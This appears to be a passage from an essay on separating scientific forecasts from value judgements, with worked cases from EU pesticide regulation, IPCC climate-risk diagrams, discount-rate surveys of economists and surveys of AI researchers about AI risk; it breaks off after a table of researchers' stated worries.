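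EFSA published the revised guidance in 2023. It found too little evidence to support a numerical goal for bumble bees and solitary bees, and most states agreed to leave the threshold undefined until more was available (EFSA, *Bees and pesticides*, 2023). By May 2026 the states had still not endorsed the guidance. They first had to change the rules on what data companies must submit, and a Commission official's presentation listed a possible vote on those changes for June (Williams, *Regulation 1107/2009*, 2026). PAN Europe (2026) complained that the Commission kept postponing it.

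Meanwhile, regulators were still using guidance from 2002, which relied on field studies that could detect only losses of more than 20% to 25%. Only four states had wanted a limit that loose. When a value question is left open, people in practice usually apply whatever rule is already in force.

### Who deals with uncertainty

Uncertainty raises value questions that are less obvious than the one EFSA could hand over in the case of bee colonies, because an assessor can build caution into an estimate without noticing that she has made a choice. EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’* announced a common method for handling uncertainty in all its scientific work. Its general principle is that assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers decide whether and how to take it into account. This is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities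 and leave others to act on them.

EFSA's work on bisphenol A only partly followed this division. Its panel estimated a probability of 57% to 73% that some other health effect began at a lower dose than the change in Th17 cells. That was a factual judgement, and the panel was right to publish it. But the panel then responded by halving the limit, using a factor of 2 in the calculation. The estimate does not imply any particular response, and another panel might have divided the limit by 5, or left it alone and told the Commission about the problem.

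In the panel's defence, a tolerable intake is a single number, so somebody has to decide how cautious it should be. Managers could decide this in advance, for instance by asking for a dose with a 95% probability of being low enough. Assessors would then calculate the dose without choosing the probability themselves. This would be what Codex calls risk assessment policy.

The EU is trying to agree on a rule like this for pesticides in streams and ponds. EFSA's models used to estimate concentrations from less than two years of weather data. A version available since 2020 uses 20 years, and the weather makes concentrations much higher in some years than in others. If regulators judge a pesticide by the 90th percentile, concentrations will exceed that level in about two years out of 20, compared with about four for the 80th percentile. EFSA can calculate either figure but told member states that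 they had to choose one. In March 2026, Williams reports, 11 states preferred the 90th percentile, seven preferred the 80th and three had no position. Once they choose, EFSA will put the percentile into its models.

This is a good way to ask a value question about a technical matter. The states only have to decide how often they are willing to let a stream exceed the level used in the safety assessment, and they can do that without understanding how pesticides move through soil. The process has been slow, however, and the states still had not decided roughly six years after EFSA delivered its analysis.

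### Does separation disguise policy as science?

Erik Millstone, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has long criticised official accounts in which scientists first establish the facts and politicians then apply values. He argues that policy judgements come in earlier, when somebody decides which effects to look for, which studies to admit and how much proof to require. If an agency presents the result as pure science, the separation gives those judgements undeserved authority. It also lets ministers and scientists hold each other responsible for the decision.

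The bisphenol A case supports much of this criticism. The definition of an adverse effect helped to reduce a limit 20,000-fold, and the Commission received that definition as part of a scientific opinion. Decades earlier, the US National Research Council had conceded the general point, describing risk assessment as largely a matter of gathering existing data and "imposing science-policy choices".

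The usual reply is that the choices are unavoidable and that writing them down makes them visible. EFSA followed a protocol it had written before the assessment, and its guidance specified how to treat changes that come before an illness, so critics could identify the rule they disliked. The two agencies then had to set out their differences in a few pages because the law required them to publish a joint document. If one agency had been responsible for both food and medicines, its staff might have settled on a definition of harm in an internal meeting and never mentioned it.

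Millstone, like the defenders of written rules, wants explicit policies. Who writes them is a harder question. EFSA took its definition of adversity from the World Health Organization and its methods from its own guidance documents, so experts wrote the policy even though Codex assigns that job to risk managers. In the bee case, ministers chose the number, and campaigners who thought it too high knew whom to blame. Written rules make the value judgement visible in both cases, but they don't ensure that whoever chose the rule can be held to account for it.

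Managers cannot write every rule in advance. Nobody drafting a general policy 20 years ago would have thought to ask ministers about Th17 cells, and most ministers could not have answered. But they could have decided whether a limit should protect people from changes that often precede disease or only from disease itself. Assessors could have shown them how each answer would have changed some earlier limits. Where the rules don't cover a case, assessors can still report a result under each of the main definitions of harm. For bisphenol A, they would have given the Commission a strict limit and a looser one, and explained which differences came from the evidence and which from the definition.

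## Climate: dangerous warming and the discount rate

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty on which climate policy rests, governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by people). They did not say what would count as dangerous, which is a mixed question. Scientists can estimate how much of a coast will flood at 2°C of warming, but whether that makes 2°C dangerous also depends on how much the coast matters and how much risk people should accept. EU pesticide law leaves a similar gap, but there ministers only had to agree on one percentage for honey bees.

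The same confusion affected research on the discount rate. An economist asked more than 2,000 colleagues for a single rate at which to discount future benefits, without asking whether they meant it as a forecast or as an ethical view. The value of preventing damage a century from now changes about sixfold depending on which they meant.

### The IPCC's rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments submitted questions for its 2001 synthesis, and the first asked what science could contribute to deciding what is "dangerous". In *Climate Change 2001*, the IPCC answered that science can provide essential evidence, but that these decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It added that decision-makers have to consider society's attitude towards risk as well as the consequences and their likelihood.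 Watson, Albritton and colleagues (2001) drafted the text. Governments approved it paragraph by paragraph, and so formally accepted that this judgement was theirs to make.

The general rule is that an assessment should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors mostly follow it by writing conditional statements. They can say how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C, but not that governments should do so. A conditional forecast works the same way. It gives a probability on a stated assumption, such as a particular policy being in force, so governments with opposite aims can both use it. Scientific panels on AI modelled on the IPCC follow a similar rule.

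It is easy to check a report for the word "should", but harder to remove the value judgements in words like "severe" and "high risk". The IPCC's best-known diagrams depend on such words.

### How experts colour the embers

In 2001 the IPCC set out five "reasons for concern" about warming:

- harm to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs
- extreme weather
- the distribution of impacts, including heavier losses in poor countries
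- total impacts worldwide
- large-scale events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet

The IPCC used five reasons for concern because no single measure, such as money, covered all the relevant risks. Each reason has a bar that changes colour from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises, which is why people call the diagrams "burning embers". In 2014 it added purple for very high risk.

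The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* reports the IPCC's latest judgement of the risk from large-scale events. The risk becomes moderate between 0.7°C and 1°C of warming, high between 1.5°C and 2.5°C, and very high between 2.5°C and 4°C. The IPCC had high confidence in the first range, medium confidence in the second and low confidence in the third.

These numbers come from expert judgement about published research. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, recounts that in 2001 IPCC authors settled them by discussion at their meetings and kept no systematic record. Critics doubted that another group would have drawn the same diagram. For a 2019 report on land, the IPCC therefore used a more formal procedure that borrowed from the Delphi method.

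Eight authors from different regions and disciplines took part. They and their colleagues first reviewed more than 300 articles and put the evidence in a shared database, and the experts agreed on what each risk level meant. Each expert then privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the temperature at which each risk would move up a level, with reasons. In a second round, they saw everyone's anonymous answers and revised their own. Finally, they met with a facilitator to discuss each transition until they agreed. For the stability of food supplies, the second round narrowed the spread of answers on where risk becomes moderate and where it becomes very high, but made little difference on where it becomes high.

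This procedure works well for the factual question of what happens at each temperature, but it does less about the value judgement in the labels. The land report counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares. Suppose two experts agree that a risk will harm 800,000 people at 1.5°C and 3 million at 2°C, but one sets the upper limit for moderate risk at a million people and the other sets it at 5 million. The first expert's diagram would show the risk leaving the moderate level just above 1.5°C, while the second's would still show it as moderate at 2°C. A government would get very different impressions from the two diagrams, even though the experts expect the same harm.

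The authors also had to choose how precise to be. A narrower temperature range is more useful to a policymaker, but they could be less confident in it, so they looked for a compromise. Anyone who follows Betz's advice to hedge a claim until it is secure faces the same choice. The 2001 authors were also cautious about colour, and considered a traffic-light scheme but left out green because they did not want to suggest that any warming was safe.

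Changes in definitions also make it harder to see what scientists have learned. In 2001, the IPCC judged that the risk of large-scale events becomes high at about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 this threshold had fallen below 2°C, which Zommers and colleagues attribute to new findings, such as evidence about ice sheets. For extreme weather, though, the 2014 report showed slightly less risk at low levels of warming than the previous report, probably in part because its authors now counted a risk as moderate only if they could detect impacts and attribute them to climate change.

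Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, collected every ember the IPCC had published since 2001. They found that the temperatures were now easy to get but the reasons for them often were not. In some cases, nobody could recover the reasons without the records of the original elicitation. They want the IPCC to collect the reasons systematically in its next assessment.

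### Who judges importance

The IPCC has changed which judgments it leaves to policymakers. For the 2007 assessment, its authors listed seven criteria for choosing reasons for concern, including the size, timing and reversibility of the impacts. They applied six and left the seventh, the importance of what was at risk, to policymakers. In 2014, the authors themselves used importance as one of the criteria for identifying key risks.

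The latest IPCC assessment returned to the stricter division. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* judges which risks could become "severe" but does not judge importance, because people value things like historic buildings and commuter railways differently. It uses four criteria for severity: how large the consequences are, how likely they are, when they will come, and how well people or ecosystems can respond. Each team of authors decided how much each criterion should count and wrote its own definition of "severe".

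That leaves much of the value judgement to the authors. Suppose one risk is a decade of deadly heatwaves that then ease, and another is the slow but permanent loss of an island's way of life. Someone who calls the second more severe is giving permanence more weight than speed. Stakeholders supplied weights of this kind in the licensing example, but here the authors choose them and do not state them as numbers.

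The authors acknowledge that their definitions rest on judgement, and they publish them so that readers can object. The IPCC (2021) also mentions the "diversity of values and objectives" in its definition of risk. Publishing the estimates behind each colour, such as the number of people harmed at each temperature, would help more. A government that disagreed with the cut-off could then recolour the diagram without redoing the science.

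### How governments chose 2°C and 1.5°C

Governments chose their temperature goals themselves, without a recommendation from any IPCC report. European Union ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996, and governments worldwide adopted it at the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, and the other governments agreed to review whether to lower the limit. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

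According to Zommers and colleagues, IPCC findings that risks grow and the capacity to adapt runs out beyond 1.5°C or 2°C informed the Paris goal. But at the Paris conference, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which appeared in 2018, so they adopted the figure before they had a full assessment of it.

An island state and an oil exporter could accept every forecast in those reports and still want different limits, partly because their exposure differs. A metre of sea-level rise could make an atoll uninhabitable and barely affect a mountainous country, and the IPCC recognised in 2001 that the basis for calling warming dangerous would vary by region. The value question is how much the rest of the world should pay to protect the atoll. Governments answered it in the Paris wording with a compromise between two round numbers, and the evidence does not show that warming suddenly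 becomes dangerous at either.

### Mapping pathways before choosing a goal

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, think it is a mistake to follow the IPCC's rule by having politicians set the goal and scientists find the best means of reaching it. They call this the "decisionist" model, and object that people can't tell whether a goal is worth pursuing until they know what effects the means will have.

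In their example, governments decide to stay below 2°C as cheaply as possible, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route turns out to use a lot of bioenergy, which comes from crops and other plants. Growing them takes land, which can raise food prices and even increase emissions. Governments now have to add food security to their goals, and some people may conclude that the 2°C limit itself needs to change.

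Edenhofer and Kowarsch want scientists to act as mapmakers and leave the navigation to politicians. Scientists and stakeholders first define the problem together. The scientists then explore several complete pathways, each with a goal, a set of policies and their side effects, and state the value assumptions behind each one. They might compare worlds with 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming, for example. The public debates the pathways, governments choose one, and scientists later check what the policies did. Because the scientists present several pathways, a minister can't easily claim that science requires the one she prefers.

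Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that people can distinguish describing from evaluating, although they hold that there are "no facts without values". They leave the weighing of goals to democratic procedures. The main practical difference from the Denver method is that they would go back to the policymakers after the experts had answered, because the answers might change what the policymakers want. An organiser can do this without mixing the questions by showing stakeholders the forecasts and asking them again how they weigh the goals.

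The choice of pathways is the weak point of this approach, because nobody can map all of them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other stakeholders in the selection, which helps, but someone still has to choose the stakeholders. They also report that some governments strongly oppose having their existing policies evaluated.

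The IPCC has tried parts of this. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions compared several levels of ambition without recommending one, and included a chapter on ethics. Edenhofer co-chaired the working group that wrote it, so he is partly describing his own practice. However, he and Kowarsch say the pathways still needed a closer link to the positions people held in political debates.

### What a discount rate contains

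Anyone who compares climate pathways has to compare money spent now with damage avoided much later. Economists do this with a discount rate, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the use of a single rate as an example of a value judgement that researchers may treat as fixed. At a constant rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) times its full amount today. (The letter e stands for a constant, about 2.718.)

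Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over a century. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the 1.4% that Nicholas Stern used in a review for the British government with the 4.5% that the American economist William Nordhaus used. Preventing $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and $11 billion at Nordhaus's. The two therefore recommended very different climate policies.

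The usual way to take a discount rate apart is the Ramsey rule, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

| Term | What it means | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | How much less people's welfare counts for each year later that they live | Ethical |
| η (eta) | How quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | Mostly ethical |
| g | How fast consumption per person will grow | Factual |

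Someone who thinks that all generations count equally will set δ at zero. She may still discount the future because she expects people to be richer then. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. A higher η therefore gives more weight to gains for poorer people, who are the present generation if the economy is growing.

Some economists estimate η from people's behaviour. Others set aside the right-hand side of the equation and forecast the return on safe investments, such as government bonds, because a government could invest its money there instead of spending it on the climate. That forecast is factual, but deciding to use it involves a value judgement, since the interest rates that savers accept today don't settle how much a government should care about people who aren't born yet.

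A single rate conceals all of this. Suppose three economists each recommend 2%.

| Economist | δ | η | Expected growth | Rate | Rate if growth is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Emil | 1% | 1 | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Farah | 0% | 2 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

They seem to agree completely, since all three value a dollar in 100 years at about 14 cents. Then new research convinces them that growth will be 1.5%. Dana's value rises to 22 cents, while Emil's falls to 8 and Farah's to 5. They now agree about growth for the first time, so their ethical differences show up in their discount rates.

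### Two thousand answers to one question

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) reported the answers of 2,160 economists he had asked by email "what real interest rate do you think should be used" to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. ("Real" means after inflation.) The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

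Martin Weitzman worked out what a future dollar would be worth at each economist's rate and averaged those values, rather than using the average rate of 4%. If one economist says 1% and another says 7%, the first values a dollar in 100 years at 37 cents and the second at less than a tenth of a cent, so the average is about 18 cents. At their average rate of 4%, the dollar would be worth less than 2 cents.

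The patient economist accounts for nearly all of that 18 cents, and her share grows with time, so the rate implied by the average starts at 4% and falls towards 1% for the very distant future. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends this method because it gives more say to people who care about the distant future, in which people with high discount rates have almost no interest. This is unfair to some people with high rates. Farah's rate is high because she thinks a dollar does more good for people who are poorer than their descendants will be, but she values the descendants' welfare no less than Dana does.

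Weitzman noticed that the answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers. For a mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives a simple formula for the value today of a dollar in t years:

value = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

With μ = 0.04, σ = 0.03 and t = 100, the term in brackets is 3.25 and the exponent is about −1.78, so the dollar is worth about 12 cents. The calculation includes the whole spread of opinion. If every economist had answered 4%, the dollar would have been worth about 2 cents.

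### Why the meaning decides the arithmetic

Whether to keep the spread depends on what the economists meant. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that the economists could have read Weitzman's question in two ways. The phrase "interest rate" suggests a forecast of what safe investments will earn, but the reference to climate change may have prompted them to think about justice between generations. Weitzman had also invited "gut feeling", which allowed for readings in between.

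Suppose they were all forecasting the average interest rate over the next century. Each answer would then be an estimate of the same true rate, with some error. If the errors are independent and have no common bias, they largely cancel out when the answers are averaged. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, here 3/√2,160, or about 0.06 percentage points. The planner can then be almost certain that the rate is close to 4%, so the dollar is worth about 2 cents.

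If the economists were all giving ethical views, there would be no true rate for their answers to converge on. Asking another 2,000 economists would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it, just as polling more residents about the colour of a bridge doesn't bring them closer to agreement. A planner who used only the average would be treating differences in values as measurement errors.

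Weitzman's method is one way to respect ethical disagreement, but Freeman and Groom note that it is contentious. Majority voting would select the median rate, which was 3% in his survey and would make the dollar worth 5 cents. Choosing between these methods means deciding how much influence each person should have, which no formula can settle.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Economists read the same journals and study the same history of interest rates, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts contain as much information as

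N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,160 forecasts and a correlation of only 0.08, N is about 12. The standard error rises to nearly 0.9 percentage points, and the gamma formula then values the dollar at 2.6 cents.

| What the answers mean | How the planner combines them | A dollar in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical views | Average the values | 12.3 cents |
| Ethical views | Use the median rate | 5.0 cents |
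| Forecasts, errors correlated at 0.08 | Average the rates and allow for an error of 0.9 points | 2.6 cents |
| Forecasts, independent errors | Average the rates | 1.8 cents |

Freeman and Groom used a more complex pattern of correlation and tested values of N from 12 to 1,000. They could not tell which value was right because nobody had asked the economists how they reached their answers. An error that all the economists share is an even bigger problem, because the spread of their answers will not reveal it. For example, if none of them foresees a century of stagnation, all their forecasts will be too high.

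The choice of interpretation matters for real policies. Freeman and Groom estimated the damage from emitting a ton of carbon at about $16 with Weitzman's method, and at $5 when they treated the answers as forecasts containing as much information as 12 independent ones. For the planned HS2 railway in England, they estimated benefits of £21 billion with the first method and £13 billion with the second. Their version of the gamma curve, fitted to the positive answers alone, falls a little less steeply than the one above. It gives a present value of 9 cents for a dollar in 100 years, which is still several times the value under the forecasting interpretation.

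Most of the economists probably mixed forecasts with ethical judgments. Freeman and Groom observe that even an ethical answer often contains a forecast of growth, which will eventually prove right or wrong. Ideally, a planner would pool the growth forecasts to reduce error but leave the ethical disagreement intact. A planner can't do this with Weitzman's data because each economist gave a single number that combined both.

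### Asking for the parts

Drupp and colleagues ran a survey in 2014 that asked about the parts of the discount rate separately. They identified 627 potential experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and 185 gave numerical answers. The experts forecast growth and the risk-free interest rate, and recommended values for δ and η. They also recommended an overall discount rate, gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with, and said how much weight a government should give to ethics and how much to forecast returns.

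| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.35 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% |
| Weight on ethics | 70% | 62% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% |

The separate answers showed less agreement on values than the IPCC had reported in 2014, when it described a broad consensus for a δ of zero or nearly zero. Zero was the most common answer, but only 38% of the experts gave a figure between 0% and 0.1%, and some went as high as 8%.

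Drupp and colleagues also showed that most experts weren't using the Ramsey rule. When they applied the rule to each expert's own answers, the mean rate was about 3.5%, while the experts' mean recommendation was 2.3%. The two rates matched for only 36 people. This isn't apparent from the medians, because the rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommendation.

Many experts explained the gap in their comments. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain, and others because nature will become scarcer and therefore more valuable. A standard correction for uncertain growth subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ is now the volatility of growth. With η at 1 and a typical volatility of 3.6%, this lowers the rate by only 0.13 percentage points, too little to explain most of the gap. Experts who mentioned the scarcity of nature recommended rates about one percentage point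 lower than the others.

Experts' answers also depended heavily on what they thought the question was about. On average, those who gave all the weight to ethics recommended a discount rate two percentage points lower than those who gave it all to forecast returns. Over 100 years, this difference changes the present value of a dollar about sevenfold. Four-fifths of the experts thought both considerations should count, which suggests many of Weitzman's economists could not have said whether their own answers were forecasts or ethical views.

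Even so, Drupp and colleagues found what they call a surprising degree of consensus. The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the experts would accept 2%, and 92% would accept at least one rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept Stern's 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%).

The agreement on 2% is useful to a government that needs one number. The agreement on the wider range of 1% to 3% is less impressive, since a dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and 5 cents at 3%. People can also accept the same rate for different reasons, as Dana, Emil and Farah do, and may disagree when a forecast changes. Drupp and colleagues found lower rates than Weitzman did, but this doesn't show that asking separately makes people more patient, because they also asked a narrower group of experts and specified that the benefits carried no risk.

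The ethical answers also raise the question of whose ethics should count. Experts based in Europe recommended 1.9% on average and the rest 2.6%, so a panel of experts based in Europe would value a dollar in 100 years twice as highly as a panel from elsewhere. An organiser could judge forecasters by waiting to see who was right or by checking their past accuracy, but there is no such test for δ. Drupp and colleagues argue that specialists have at least thought harder about the issue than most people. That is a good reason to hear their arguments, but a weaker reason to let them choose the number. Nesje, another member of the team, later worked on a survey that included philosophers. They agreed with the economists on much but were more likely to reject the standard utilitarian framework altogether.

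Separating the questions lets officials make the ethical choices and forecasters estimate growth. Officials might decide after a public debate that δ should be 0 and η should be 1, which makes the discount rate equal to the growth rate. If forecasters expect growth of 1.6%, a dollar in 100 years is worth 20 cents today. If they later lower their forecast to 1%, that dollar is worth 37 cents today, and nobody has to reopen the ethical debate.

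That works only if the questions cover what people care about. An expert who worries mainly about vanishing forests cannot express that through δ, η or g, and will either leave it out or distort one of those answers. Drupp and colleagues included a box for comments, which about half of the respondents used. Without the comments, they would have seen that experts were departing from the Ramsey rule but would have had to guess why.

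## How AI risk surveys mix forecasts with preferences

Drupp and colleagues asked economists about the parts of the discount rate as well as the rate itself, so they could tell that economists accepted the same rate for different reasons. Surveys of AI experts more often ask for an overall judgment, such as how bad AI will be, how much concern a danger deserves, or how fast progress should go. Each answer combines what the expert expects with what she cares about, but readers often take it as a forecast. Three prominent surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts, University College London (UCL) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mix the two in different ways.

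### Rating and forecasting at once

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of the people it contacted (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" after the paper on the 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025. It does not seem to have published them since. The newest available answers are therefore three years old, and are best read as a record of what researchers believed before any of today's leading AI systems existed.

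Nearly all respondents answered a question about AI's long-run impact. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five levels of overall impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median researcher put 5% on the worst level, the mean was 9%, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%.

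This is a mixed question because respondents have to judge how good or bad each possible future would be before they can say how likely each rating is. Suppose Gita and Hugo both see a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance that AI will do all the work, everyone will live comfortably, and elections will stop mattering. Gita thinks that life would be pleasant and rates it "on balance good". Hugo thinks permanently losing self-government is about as bad as extinction. Gita therefore puts 2% on the worst level and Hugo puts 22%, although they expect the same things to happen. The same problem affects the survey's more optimistic finding that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

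Critics have mostly objected to other features of the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, points out that not every researcher thinks such machines will ever exist. The question assumes they will, which does little harm as long as people who quote the result mention the assumption. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the machines will exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10%, though her overall estimate of disaster from them is 5%. Dietterich's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the survey concentrates on how much people should worry, when policymakers need a careful analysis of each risk.

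### What "disempowerment" leaves open

AI Impacts knew that "extremely bad" might cover many things short of extinction, so in 2022 it added more direct questions. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions. All asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
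|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to critics that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), she had already guessed from similar results in 2022 that much of the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was for disasters on the scale of extinction. She adds in the FAQ that researchers who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so a few worried specialists can't have produced the result.

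This responds well to the suspicion that researchers filled the worst level with minor complaints, but less well to the problem of mixing, because the direct questions also contain a value judgement. Respondents have to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. Suppose Ines sees a 5% chance of extinction and no other disaster, while Joel sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance that AI systems will rule for ever and treat people kindly. If Joel thinks kindly rule is as bad as extinction, he and Ines will both answer 5% to all four questions. If he doesn't, he will answer 1%. So even when different wordings get similar answers, readers can't tell how much of the 5% is the chance of extinction and how much is the chance of other outcomes that respondents judge to be as bad.

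Grace accepts much of this. She writes in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability researchers put on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes. She warns that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. Many people have done so anyway. Scientific American describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey for a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", a figure that apparently comes from the version of the question with the time limit. It leaves disempowerment out of its description of the figure, although it later says that people define "doom" differently.

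Grace also argues that the difference often doesn't matter, because both outcomes would be terrible. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, but the difference matters more to someone choosing between policies. Vaccine stockpiles might prevent an engineered virus from killing everyone, but they would do nothing to keep voters in charge. A law against letting AI systems set budgets might keep voters in charge without protecting anyone from a virus.

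The means agree less well than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of a Harvard event's audience that used AI Impacts' wording, gives the researchers' mean answer to the direct question without a time limit as 16.2%. Their mean for the "extremely bad" level was 9%, even though that level sounds broader. Dividing 100 points among five levels may have lowered each share, or researchers may have been thinking of disasters caused by less advanced AI. Some may also have counted disempowerment as merely bad. Every respondent answered both kinds of question, so comparing each person's two answers might help explain the difference, but only a separate question about disempowerment could settle it.

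Even the medians are less precise than they look. In the group with a median of 5%, 47% of people gave at least 10%, so no more than 3% can have given a number between 5% and 10%. If slightly more than 3% of the group had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. This may be why the question about losing control of AI got a higher median than the broader question about AI advances, although logically its median should have been the same or lower.

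### Equal concern for unequal risks

About half of the respondents also judged how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next 30 years, on a scale from none to extreme. Some 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might rank highly because it is especially disastrous, especially likely or both, and that with their results "there is no way to disambiguate these considerations".

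A simple calculation shows how much this hides. Suppose an expert's concern is proportional to expected harm (chance times size).

| Harm | Chance | Size | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos disrupt an election | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| An engineered virus causes a pandemic | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The expert should be equally concerned about both risks and could honestly tick "substantial" for each, but a government would want to treat them very differently. New evidence could at most double the expected harm from the videos, because their probability can't exceed 100%, while it could raise the expected harm from the virus many times over. Research into how likely the virus is might therefore be far more valuable than similar research on the videos. A country can also learn from a disrupted election and do better next time, but it would be unwise to rely on learning from a pandemic in the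 same way.

Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes would be more concerned about the virus, while someone who thinks the government can do nothing about it might be less concerned. So two experts may choose different answers even if they agree on how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

### How fast to go and what to fund

AI Impacts also asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the following five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

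| Preferred rate | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

To answer, a researcher had to forecast what would happen at each speed and then decide which result she preferred. The instructions were to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so she didn't have to guess whether a company or country that slowed down would fall behind. But she still had to guess whether slower progress would make AI safer and how many sick people would wait longer for a cure. One researcher might have chosen "somewhat slower" because he feared a catastrophe, and another because she expected AI to be safe but wanted workers to have more time to adapt.

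*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result is not directly comparable with the 35% who preferred a slower rate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, because supporting a slowdown is different from feeling optimistic about one. Even if AI Impacts repeated its own question and got a higher figure, the increase would not show whether researchers now expected more harm or had become less willing to risk it.

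When asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with how much it does now, a clearer majority of researchers, about 70%, said more, up from 49% in 2016. The answer depends on how much research the respondent thinks is already being done, what she expects more of it to achieve, and what she would give up to pay for it. AI researchers know a lot about the first two, but their expertise gives them no special authority over the third, and some of them would receive the money.

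Another set of questions in the same survey came closer to separating the judgements behind a priority. It summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Some 54% of researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A single question about priority would not have shown this difference, although judgements about what is important or valuable still depend partly on respondents' values.

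### One greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that the UCL team ran in June and July 2024. The team invited researchers with AI papers in a large online archive. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the final sample was about 4% of the people invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

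| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

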